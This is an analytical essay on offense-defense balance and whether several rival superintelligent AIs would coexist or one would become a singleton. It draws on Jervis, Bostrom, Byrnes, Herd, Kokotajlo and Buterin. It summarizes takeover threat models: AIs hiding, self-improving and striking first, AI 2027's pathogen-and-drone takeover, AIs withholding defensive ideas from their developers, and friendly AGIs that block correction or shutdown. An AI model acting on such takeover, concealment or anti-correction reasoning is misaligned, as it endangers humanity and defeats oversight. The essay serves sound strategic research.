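# Offense, defense and the stability of a world with several superintelligent AIs

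## What offense, defense and a world of several powerful AIs mean here

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one company or government builds one, others may soon do the same, and the world could then contain two or three at once. Suppose their goals conflict and each can seriously harm the others by breaking into their computers, destroying the buildings that house them, or using means no human has thought of. Some may be aligned, meaning their goals fit human interests, and others misaligned.

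Such a standoff could end in one of three ways. The AIs may hold each other in check, so that several of them, or several powers that command AIs, keep independent power permanently. This is called a multipolar outcome. The AIs may instead agree to divide what they would otherwise fight over. Or one may overpower the rest and become a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can resist. Humans could fare badly in any of these cases.

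Arguments about which ending to expect depend largely on two quantities. The first is the lead, or how far ahead in time one AI is of the next. The lag-attack-defense model, a formal model of such contests, calls this lag time. A lead gives an AI a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for that AI to dominate everyone else. The second quantity is the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it, for a given pair of rivals and a given aim. A contest is offense-dominant if attack takes fewer resources than defense, and defense-dominant if it takes more. How much a lead matters depends partly on this balance. A one-month lead may be decisive if a month is enough to develop a weapon that nobody can stop, and worth very little if the laggard can protect itself with few resources.

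### The security dilemma

Political scientists worked out most of these ideas for states with armies. Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to hold on to one's own. The defense has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold territory.

Jervis wanted to explain why countries that are content with what they have still end up in arms races and wars. No authority above them can enforce promises, so each has to look after itself, and many of the steps that make one country safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but whatever the British intended, the same navy could raid any coast, cut off a rival's trade and isolate its colonies. An AI would face the same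 problem if it searched common software for flaws to protect its own machines, because every flaw it found would also be a way into a rival's machines.

How badly the dilemma bites depends, in Jervis's account, on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance. The other is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A line of forts protects a country and cannot march into the next one, so a state that builds only forts shows that it has no plans to invade. Putting the variables together gives four possible worlds:

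| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be safe enough |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; an arms build-up gives warning of it | Doubly stable |

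Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed they lived in it.

The outlook on the second variable is poor for AIs. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI systems as inherently dual-use. Software that recognizes patterns can detect an intruder on a network, or it can help build an attack that evades the network's defenses. A data center looks much the same from the outside in either case. Unless someone finds a way to inspect what the processors are doing, rival AIs will probably be in the top row of the table, where nearly everything depends on which column they are in.

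Jervis also separated two questions about the balance that people often confuse. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attack. The second is whether, with the forces already in place, a side does better to strike or to wait to be attacked. The answer to the first governs arms races. If defense is cheaper, each side can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the rounds shrink until they stop. The answer to the second governs crises. If striking first is better, two sides that would both prefer peace have reason to attack as soon as war looks likely, because each expects the other to do so. The first-strike advantage is how much attacking first raises a side's chance of winning. It can be large even where defense is generally cheap. For instance, an unprotected missile is useful only to a side that launches it before the enemy hits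 it on the ground.

### The balance as a ratio

"Easier" is vague, and critics complained that the theory had no agreed definition of its central term. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio above one favors the defense.

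A single ratio is of limited use, though, because it changes with the attacker's goal and target. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with three invented countries. Countryland, which lies on open plains, wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace. It has to spend three dollars for each dollar that Nationplace spends on trenches and troops, so the ratio is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio may drop to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard the whole country. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has a long, exposed coast, attack costs half as much as defense, so the ratio is 1:2.

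So the balance depends on who is fighting whom, and over what. Bigger aims do not always help the attacker. Jervis observed that conquest usually gets harder the deeper an army pushes, since its supply lines lengthen and the defenders fight harder on home ground. Aims matter for AIs too, because the balance for knocking a rival out for a week differs from the balance for erasing every copy of it, even if the rivals and the weapons are the same. The ratio can also change as both sides spend more, and it differs from one kind of fighting to another. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the old rule of thumb that an invading army needs three times the defender's numbers, and notes that many people believe hacking favors the attacker instead. Corsi and colleagues add that a single AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another.

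There is a further complication, which matters a great deal for rival AIs because nobody has cast one of them as the attacker in advance. Two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Say that Countryland still needs three dollars to overcome one dollar of Nationplace's defense. Its own plains are so open, however, and Nationplace has built its forces so completely around attack, that each dollar of Nationplace's attack takes six dollars to stop. The ratio is 3:1 when Countryland attacks and 1:6 when Nationplace does. The essay multiplies them, a method it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann, to get the compound offense-defense balance:

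3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

When the compound balance is below one, both sides lean toward spending on attack, even though Countryland is a poor attacker. If Countryland spends a dollar on attack, Nationplace has to spend about 33 cents on defense. If Countryland spends that dollar on defense instead, it cancels about 17 cents of Nationplace's attack, so attack does twice as much. A dollar of attack by Nationplace forces Countryland to spend six dollars on defense, while a dollar of defense cancels three dollars of Countryland's attack, so attack again does twice as much. The factor is always the same for both sides. If the two ratios are A and B, each side gets 1/(A × B) times as much from a dollar of attack as from a dollar of defense, so both lean toward attack whenever A × B is below one.

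The compound figure measures pressure toward war but does not predict whether war will happen, because it leaves out what each side would gain by winning and how much damage the winner would suffer. Countryland, which is weaker in both roles, might well prefer to negotiate.

Countryland could also fortify its borders until an attack by Nationplace takes as many resources as stopping it. This changes the 1:6 balance to 1:1 and raises the compound balance to 3:1, so both countries now do better to defend. Stateground, however, has a secret stock of contagious pathogens that it has never used on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The new walls remove that fear. The essay puts the balance for this pair at 1:50 and averages it with the 3:1 (using the geometric mean, the square root of the product) to get roughly 1:4 for the whole system. It leaves open which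 averaging rule to use. An average seems the wrong measure for a group of three AIs, since one pair at 1:50 is enough to start a war however secure the other pairs are.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages a rival from attacking by making the attack likely to fail. Countryland's walls are an example, and so is software without known flaws. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would make the rival regret attacking even if the attack succeeded. It requires a secure second strike, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing an attack. Jervis took nuclear weapons as the standard case. Neither superpower could stop a nuclear attack, but attacking made no sense because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. Jervis judged this equivalent to a strong advantage for the defense.

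Both forms of deterrence rely on hardening, which makes assets difficult to destroy, and dispersal, which spreads them out so that no single attack can destroy them all. Jervis counted the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier. But he also noticed that under deterrence by punishment, protecting a population can serve offense, because a state that could shield all its people could attack others without fearing retaliation. An AI that had hidden everything it cared about would be in the same position, so its rivals would have reason to worry about its shelters as much as its weapons.

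Punishment also requires more than denial does. The victim has to know who attacked it, and one feature of cyber conflict that Lohn examines is the difficulty of attributing attacks quickly or exactly. The attacker also has to value something that the victim can still reach.

### How rival AIs differ from rival states

Some of what kept states cautious may not apply to AIs, or may apply differently, most obviously because of the speed of change. In Europe, the balance between offense and defense could take centuries to shift. According to the historian John Nef, whom Jervis quotes, fortresses gave defenders the upper hand from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, firearms undid this at the end of the fifteenth, and defenders regained much of their advantage after about 1660. The balance could also shift within a single campaign, but peaceful states could usually count on some warning,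 because weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. A state could stay lightly armed until a neighbor began to arm. If an AI can design and field a new weapon in weeks, most of that warning disappears. The propositions about cyber conflict that Lohn collects from earlier work already include rapid technological change and fleeting superiority. It is hard to say whether faster change makes attack more or less likely. An advantage that lasts a few weeks may vanish before its holder can exploit it, but it also gives the holder a reason to hurry.

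AIs also differ from states in that they can be copied and kept in many places, whereas a state cannot quickly duplicate its army or keep a spare copy of its territory. Corsi and colleagues describe distillation, which transfers what a large model has learned into a smaller one that runs on modest hardware. Jervis argued that states can be patient partly because, unlike people, they are hard to kill. A state that a surprise attack cannot destroy does not have to react to every ambiguous sign of a threat. A widely copied AI would share this advantage, as long as some copy survived with enough hardware to run on. But a rival that stole a copy would immediately gain the victim's abilities and could take its time studying the copy for weaknesses. Identical copies presumably have identical flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

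Fear of infecting its own people held Stateground back from using biological weapons, and the same fear gives real governments a reason to avoid contagious ones. An AI doesn't need air or food, so a pandemic or a ruined harvest would hurt it only through the people and machines it relies on. That dependence is a serious constraint at present, because humans run the power stations, chip factories and repair crews. An AI with robots able to do that work would no longer have this reason for restraint. Weapons that are close to suicidal for a state could then become usable, and humans would be exposed to them in a way that neither AI would be.

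### Whether anyone can know the balance in advance

The most common objection to this approach is that nobody can measure the balance until the war is over. Jervis himself supplies much of the evidence. In 1914 most decision-makers thought the attacker had a big advantage, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Britain and France then expected the next war to favor the defense as well, but German tanks broke through in 1940. Even a recent war may not settle the question. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defense's advantage, but later work cast doubt on this.

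The cost of cyber operations is even harder to estimate. Lohn reports that estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. With inputs this uncertain, analysts cannot distinguish a compound balance of 1:2 from one of 2:1. Human forecasters would have even less evidence about weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent, though the AIs themselves might judge better.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied that critics had exaggerated how hard the measurement is. However, their reply concerns armies fighting over territory, and territory has no clear counterpart in a fight between AIs. Lohn's approach is more modest and applies more easily to AIs. He doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, and instead asks which way AI is likely to push it. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the offense (for example, attackers need only one success),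 nine that it favors the defense (for example, defenders can watch their own networks), and 48 broader claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how each would change as AI improved. He identified 44 expected effects, some helping attackers and some helping defenders, but reached no overall verdict.

A government choosing which technologies to speed up only needs to know whether each one shifts the balance toward offense or defense. Knowing this helps much less in predicting whether a standoff between AIs will hold. If the compound balance moves from 1:50 to 1:10, it has moved a long way toward defense, but both sides still get ten times as much from a dollar spent on attack as from a dollar spent on defense.

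## The case that attack wins and one AI remains

If attack is much easier than defense, the obvious prediction is that rival AIs will fight and one will win. Several writers predict this or something close to it, for different reasons. Nick Bostrom points to the size of the leader's lead. Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd stress that attacking may be much easier than defending, especially for an AI that prepares in secret. A further argument depends only on time. Rivals have to maintain a balance every year, and a singleton has to form only once to end it.

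### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom, a philosopher, made the best-known case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes the relevant chapter. Bostrom argues that an ordinary lead might be enough for a single AI project to achieve "complete world domination". Leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI progress accelerates, a lead of that length can mean a large difference in ability, even if the second project's takeoff begins before the first's has finished.

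A small lead in time can become a large lead in capability if growth accelerates. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's ability doubles in six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that its ability would grow without limit by the end of a year. A rival follows the same path one month behind. When the rival starts, the leader is only 9% more capable. A month before the end of the leader's year, it is twice as capable, and three days before the end it is eleven times as capable. In practice the leader would hit a ceiling, and the rival would reach the same ceiling a month later, so the leader has to act while the gap is wide.

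The gap can narrow because ideas leak and governments may seize a leader's winnings. It can also widen. An AI may have an advantage in loyalty, since a human faction planning to take over the world has to worry that some members will turn against it.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a group of humans would. Part of the reason is risk aversion. Suppose a government already has 90% of what it wants and is offered a gamble with an even chance of everything or nothing. The gamble is worth only 50% on average, so the government declines. An AI that wants as many resources as possible, and expects only 10% of them if it keeps the peace, would accept. Moral rules and domestic politics also restrain humans. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that whoever holds such an advantage has reason to take the first opportunity that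 would work, because rivals may catch up and later opportunities may be worse.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the argument in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and even that would give it the equivalent of only $10 trillion, a modest share of world output. The required jump depends on the starting budget, though. A project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach $10 trillion.

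One reader replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Critics answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, accepted the point about allies but said an AI would find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Christiano granted that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he doubted that such a jump would happen.

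### Why friendly AIs might fail to protect everyone else

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes, who works on AI safety, considered a world where powerful, well-behaved AIs already exist and a dangerous one gets loose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) He argued that the good AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios, and he gave four reasons.

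Good AIs might fail to stop a bad one for four reasons. Attack can be easier than defense. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs one pathogen and a way to release it, while the defenders have to protect billions of people. Humans also may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. A defender might need to search private networks or shut down a laboratory within minutes, and its owners would probably want to approve each step, while the bad AI could act without approval. Protecting every power grid, water system and hospital would also cost a great deal, and people have other uses for the money. Finally, if some attacks are unstoppable once they begin, the only reliable defense is to prevent bad AIs from existing at all, which requires power over everyone who might build one.

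Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought the remaining options were extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that doesn't let humans correct or switch it off, or building a massive defense against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe. He considered it unlikely that anyone would carry these out well. Forcible prevention would need an enforcer that no laboratory or government could resist, which is close to being a singleton. So on Byrnes's account, even a successful defense might leave one power dominant.

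His reasons don't all apply to every contest between superintelligences. Distrust and tight budgets handicap an AI that answers to cautious humans, but they would not handicap two misaligned AIs that have both escaped human control. In a contest between those two, the only reason that still applies is the advantage of attack itself.

### Hiding, then striking first

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that any AI disobeys. Herd supposes that developers learn to make AIs that reliably follow orders, and that more and more people then own one that can improve itself. He asks, "How long until someone tells their AGI to hide, self-improve, and take over?"

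The AI in his scenario would first move out of its rivals' sight, into ordinary-looking factories, underground, or as far from Earth as necessary. There it would build machines that build more machines, use them to make itself smarter and develop weapons, and attack once it had a weapon that worked. The attacks Herd lists include sending explosive drones at data centers and at the people who control rival AIs, faking messages to set off a nuclear exchange, and altering the paths of asteroids. He says a superintelligence would find better methods. He thinks attack has the advantage partly for physical reasons: "It's harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise."

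Hiding would undermine deterrence by both denial and punishment, because rivals could not prepare for a weapon they had never seen or retaliate against assets they could not find.

Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. In this kind of game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If they played repeatedly, a player could punish a betrayal in the next round, but a victim that has lost everything gets no next round. To see when the comparison holds, suppose that two AIs are competing for resources worth 100 and that a war destroys a fifth of them. Whichever AI strikes first wins 80% of the time, and if both strike together, each has an even chance. One AI's average results would then be:

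| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI waits** | 50 | 16 |
| **This AI strikes** | 64 | 40 |

Striking is better in both columns, so both AIs strike and average 40, although they would have had 50 each if both had waited. This result depends on the first-strike advantage. If striking first wins only 60% of the time, it averages 48 against a rival that waits, so an AI that is confident its rival will wait does better to wait too. With these numbers, striking first against a waiting rival is better only if it wins more than 62.5% of the time.

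Secrecy could also work against the attacker, because an AI that can hide factories can also hide copies of itself. A rival that strikes first then can't be sure of destroying it. Herd's scenario is most convincing if only one AI hides, or if one starts much earlier than the others. He thinks a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments could coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have, "but not indefinitely", unless the AIs devise forms of cooperation that no human has thought of. He presents the scenario as frighteningly likely rather than certain, and asks readers to convince him he is wrong.

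Kokotajlo (2025) stated the general claim most directly in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to a critique of AI 2027, where he wrote that "offense generally beats defense" in the relevant sense for AI. He made the remark in passing, without a full argument, but his other comments in the exchange suggest his reasons. He accepted that a rival with an aligned AI could foil any particular strategy, such as a bioweapon, by preparing for it. But he worried that a more capable AI might choose a strategy the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their preparations. This argument assumes that an attacker needs an advantage in only one area and that the attacker is ahead. Kokotajlo thought the defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead, but Tom Davidson, another researcher in the exchange, disagreed.

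Kokotajlo favored an international body to govern the development of AGI, and thought it reasonably likely to work even if offense beats defense. He did not conclude that a single AI should take over.

### The argument from permanence

Even if all these writers overestimate the power of attack, and rival AIs are usually safe from one another, a singleton might still be the most likely outcome in the long run. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggested that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" once it formed, because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop any challenger from emerging. A balance among several AIs would face some chance each year that one of them finds a new weapon, misreads a warning or gets far enough ahead to attack.

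Even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. If a balance has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% chance of lasting 50 years, a 13% chance of lasting 100, and less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. Sebastian Hagen, a commenter on Grace's post, considered it extremely likely that a single AI would eventually win a decisive advantage, since if this doesn't happen at the start it can still happen later, and intelligent life might have billions of years ahead of it.

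The 2% is an invented figure, but we can roughly check it against history. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. At a risk of 2% a year, their balance would have had about a one-in-five chance of lasting until 2026. Its survival is therefore only mild evidence for a lower risk.

The calculation also assumes that the risk never falls, but it might fall if defenders learn to counter existing weapons or the rivals become better at watching each other. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance that the balance never collapses is about 67%. A falling risk does not help much, however, if it levels off above zero. At a steady 0.1% a year, only 37% of balances would last a thousand years, and fewer than 1% would last five thousand.

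People who expect a singleton reply that the risk is unlikely to fall smoothly, because every generation of AI could open up a new field of technology. Defenders might catch up with one set of weapons only to face another a few months later, and any of these could favor the attacker. This argument is strongest while technology is changing quickly. If AIs eventually discover nearly everything that physics allows, surprising new technologies should become rarer, and whichever side had the advantage then might keep it.

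A second reason for doubt is that no great power has ever eliminated every rival. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons, and the world is less dominated by one country today. But a singleton doesn't have to eliminate its rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive if its holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Hagen likewise thought a dominant AI could let others exist as long as it limited their power. Past hegemons couldn't watch every laboratory on Earth, and most had no desire to try.

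Even so, one AI's dominance might not be permanent. SteveG, another commenter on Grace's post, argued that a small AI might survive unnoticed for tens of thousands of years, or leave at close to the speed of light. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) raises the possibility of a threat that destroys any power, whatever that power does to prevent it, in which case no singleton would last forever.

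The argument needs a singleton to last much longer than a balance, but not forever. Suppose balances collapse into singletons at 2% a year, while singletons break up into balances at 0.1% a year. In the long run, the world would spend 2/(2 + 0.1) = 95% of its years under a singleton. If both broke down at 2% a year, it would spend half its years under each. The result therefore depends heavily on how stable a singleton would be, and nobody has ever observed one. The calculation also assumes that every collapse produces a winner, but a war could instead ruin all sides or reduce three AIs to two.

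The argument from permanence also doesn't establish that a singleton would come about through attack. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but he was including those that form peacefully.

### Whether the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly

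The nearest thing to a historical test came after the Second World War. The United States detonated its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union detonated its first on August 29, 1949. For those four years, the United States could destroy cities with atomic bombs and no other country could retaliate in kind.

Some Americans wanted to exploit the lead. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes serious discussion of building up the arsenal, then threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack and carrying out the threat if necessary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who became a RAND Corporation consultant in 1948, supported a preventive war. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he expected Soviet spies to help Moscow build a bomb and thought war would be inevitable once it had an arsenal. Supporters of these ideas kept arguing for them into the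 1950s, but the US government never acted on them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Instead, the monopoly ended and an arms race followed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that this race brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. It notes that President Kennedy put the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, the crisis carried as much risk as 20 to 34 years at a 2% annual risk.

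People who expect a singleton can read this history as support. One participant in the nuclear weapons discussion thought that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but chose not to. On that reading, the world stayed multipolar because people held back, and a superintelligence that did not care how many people died would not have done so.

Others doubt that the American nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage. The bombs of the time had a yield of around 20 kilotons, a small fraction of what later weapons reached, and mass production began only after 1950. The Soviet Union had recently lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and recovered. Losing several more cities might have provoked it to overrun western Europe rather than surrender. If this is correct, even a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built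 was not decisive. People who expect an AI lead to be decisive reply that software, unlike bombs, is trivial to copy, so the leader could use its advantage at once. This is true of hacking tools, but drones or pathogens designed by an AI would still have to be made in factories or laboratories.

If the United States had stopped the Soviet Union from building a nuclear bomb, it would also have had to stop Britain, China, India and every later candidate to keep its monopoly. Skeptics think it could not have done this. Others argue that inspectors with unlimited access, backed by the only nuclear arsenal, would have done at least as well as today's inspectors, who need each government's cooperation.

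The wider question came up again in 2026, in an online debate about whether AI would end great-power rivalry for good. Critics of that prediction cited Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseen, the century would end with world government, the collapse of civilization or human extinction. None of these happened. Supporters answered that Russell had wrongly expected rapid military progress to continue. In 2000 the hydrogen bomb was still the most powerful weapon, and no country could reliably shoot down a large missile attack. Supporters thought AI would restart rapid military progress.

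The critics doubted that progress had stopped, since bombs had become about a thousand times more powerful in the meantime. They credited the peace to the weapons themselves, which made retaliation easy and interception hard, and to agreements such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. If they are right, faster progress alone would not produce a singleton. An AI would have to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate, which the United States never managed to do to the Soviet Union after 1949.

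## The case that defense and deterrence keep several AIs in power

An AI might leave its rivals alone because it fears retaliation, because their defenses would probably defeat an attack, or because the other AIs would unite against it. People who expect several AIs to stay in power often mix these reasons together, but each applies under different conditions.

Good defenses work against any attacker, even one that doesn't mind losing what it has, while retaliation deters only an attacker that the victim can still identify and hurt. A coalition can protect an AI that could neither defend itself nor retaliate alone, if its other members choose to fight.

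### Defenses that keep up with the leader

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a detailed case for defense in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen pathogens that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone carries them. Drones kill most of the survivors.

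Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly where they were, even though the story also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then.

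He gave rough numbers for airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that read the genetic code of unfamiliar viruses in the environment could also detect a pathogen before anyone fell ill.

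Buterin argued that defenses can deter an attack without being perfect, though he did not think these measures would make a biological war safe. If an attack has a high chance of at least partly failing, an AI that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to try it.

He is also more optimistic about software than most security experts, as he acknowledged. If only an attacker had a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, the tool would find many. But if everyone had one, programmers would use it to find and fix bugs before releasing their code. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called bug-free code a very plausible end point. He expects some bugs to remain, because people can't always specify exactly what they want a program to do and won't pay for perfection in a game or a shopping app, but he doesn't expect them in the systems that keep people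 alive.

The argument requires that physical security stays in the hands of many local authorities that the leading AI does not control, that the leader cannot hack all of their defenses at once, and that it cannot talk people out of defending themselves. To meet the last condition, Buterin wants people, starting with politicians and officials, to have their own AIs that check what they see and hear. Such an AI could be useful even if it were somewhat less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

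Most of this concerns protecting humans. An AI that only has to protect itself has an easier job in some ways. It can't catch a disease, and it can patch a weakness in its code almost as soon as it finds one, which nobody can do for the human body. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suggested that contests between machines might favor the defense, or at least not the offense, for these reasons. The AI would still need buildings and electricity, though, which take much longer to repair than code.

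#### Protecting targets instead of hunting attackers

Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that find and stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). Finding every attacker requires watching everyone, which in practice means giving one power control of a worldwide surveillance system. A superintelligence that took over this system could use it to attack. Air filters and secure software are much less useful to an attacker. They also suit a world of rival AIs better, because an AI that hunts for threats inside another's territory looks as though it is preparing to attack.

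Kokotajlo agreed that armor is better where it is possible, but thought it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thought superintelligence was similar, and that the safest approach was to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned.

Defending against every kind of attack may also be impossible. Wiblin asked Buterin about an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argues that AI will speed up research in every field and that an advantage for attackers in just one of them could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin replied that fields where defense has the advantage can compensate for those where it doesn't. He gave the example of warfare, which has produced powerful offensive weapons over the past thousand years without clearly becoming more favorable to attackers overall.

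Whether strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another depends on how the attack works. Secure software can stop an AI from making a pathogen if the AI has to hack into a laboratory to do it, but not if it has its own laboratory. Strength in one field therefore helps most against an attacker that must succeed in several fields, and helps little against one that can choose the least protected route. Buterin thought it plausible that mature technology would be reasonably good for defense, but sudden jumps on the way there could tempt someone to attack while old defenses no longer work.

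#### How far behind the second-strongest AI can be

The second-strongest AI has to install its defenses before the leader is ready to attack. *Reply to Vitalik on d acc* raises the worry that a small difference in intelligence could produce a very large difference in offensive power. ("D acc" is defensive acceleration, Vitalik Buterin's term for speeding up protective technology.) If so, a close second might be no safer than a distant one. The outcome depends on how long the leader takes to develop an attack, how long the follower takes to develop a defense, and how far behind the follower is. *The polarity problem* presents models that use these quantities.

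Buterin agrees that defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He wants AI technology to spread so that this doesn't happen, and he considers a race to make one country or company dominant dangerous in itself. He did not call for faster progress at the frontier, even by developers who release their models openly. He also thinks slowing the development of superintelligence would help by giving defenders more time.

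### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo's main objection was that there might be no friendly second-strongest AI. He imagines the leading companies buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors in 2028. Most new technology then comes from the AIs of two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. Both sets of AIs are misaligned, and if they make a deal, nobody else has much influence. The air filters, virus sensors and personal AI advisers that Buterin hopes for would come from the same AIs that are planning the attack.

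Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on the post that if one defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. He doubted that more companies would solve this, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson thought that AIs would find it risky to hold back ideas for defensive projects. OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI missed, the employees would have evidence that the AI was misaligned, and they could train it not to hide ideas.

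Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. He compared the employees to members of the public who worry about OpenAI becoming too powerful. Outside experts could list reforms that OpenAI should make but hasn't made, but most people would not treat the omissions as proof of bad intent. Similarly, a few employees might suspect the AI while their bosses accepted its explanations. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, answered that employees have far more power over their company's AI than those members of the public have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and was committed to defense, but he was assuming that the company's leaders would trust it.

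Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of caution about AI, also worried about the timing of defenses. He asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. He noted that even after the Covid pandemic, governments had not made large, rapid investments in preventing the next disaster. His examples show that useful defenses can arrive late even when nobody is sabotaging them. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence protecting itself, since it would not have to wait for voters or budgets.

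The objection about who builds the defenses weakens Buterin's hopes for humans more than it weakens the prediction that several AIs will keep power. An AI has no reason to sabotage its own protection. If OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs secured themselves against each other, perhaps neither could win, however badly humans fared. An AI that relies on a rival's chips or software is an exception, because they could contain hidden flaws.

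Kokotajlo also distinguished surviving the first attack from winning the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid so well that no AI could hack it, but to stay independent it would still have to hold off an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Defenses like those Buterin describes could prevent a quick, clean victory without saving the weaker side from a slow defeat.

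Kokotajlo and Buterin still agree on several points. Kokotajlo accepted that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defense. He also shared Buterin's concern about assuming that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it's aligned. Buterin worries that if that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would have any countermeasures left. He says people can still change how much power the leader has over everyone else. Lohn takes a similar view of cyber conflict, where he thinks the goal should be to shift the balance toward defense, whichever side it favors now.

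Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds the defensive tools and when. He predicted that Buterin would find no one able to build them until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

### The attacker's dilemma

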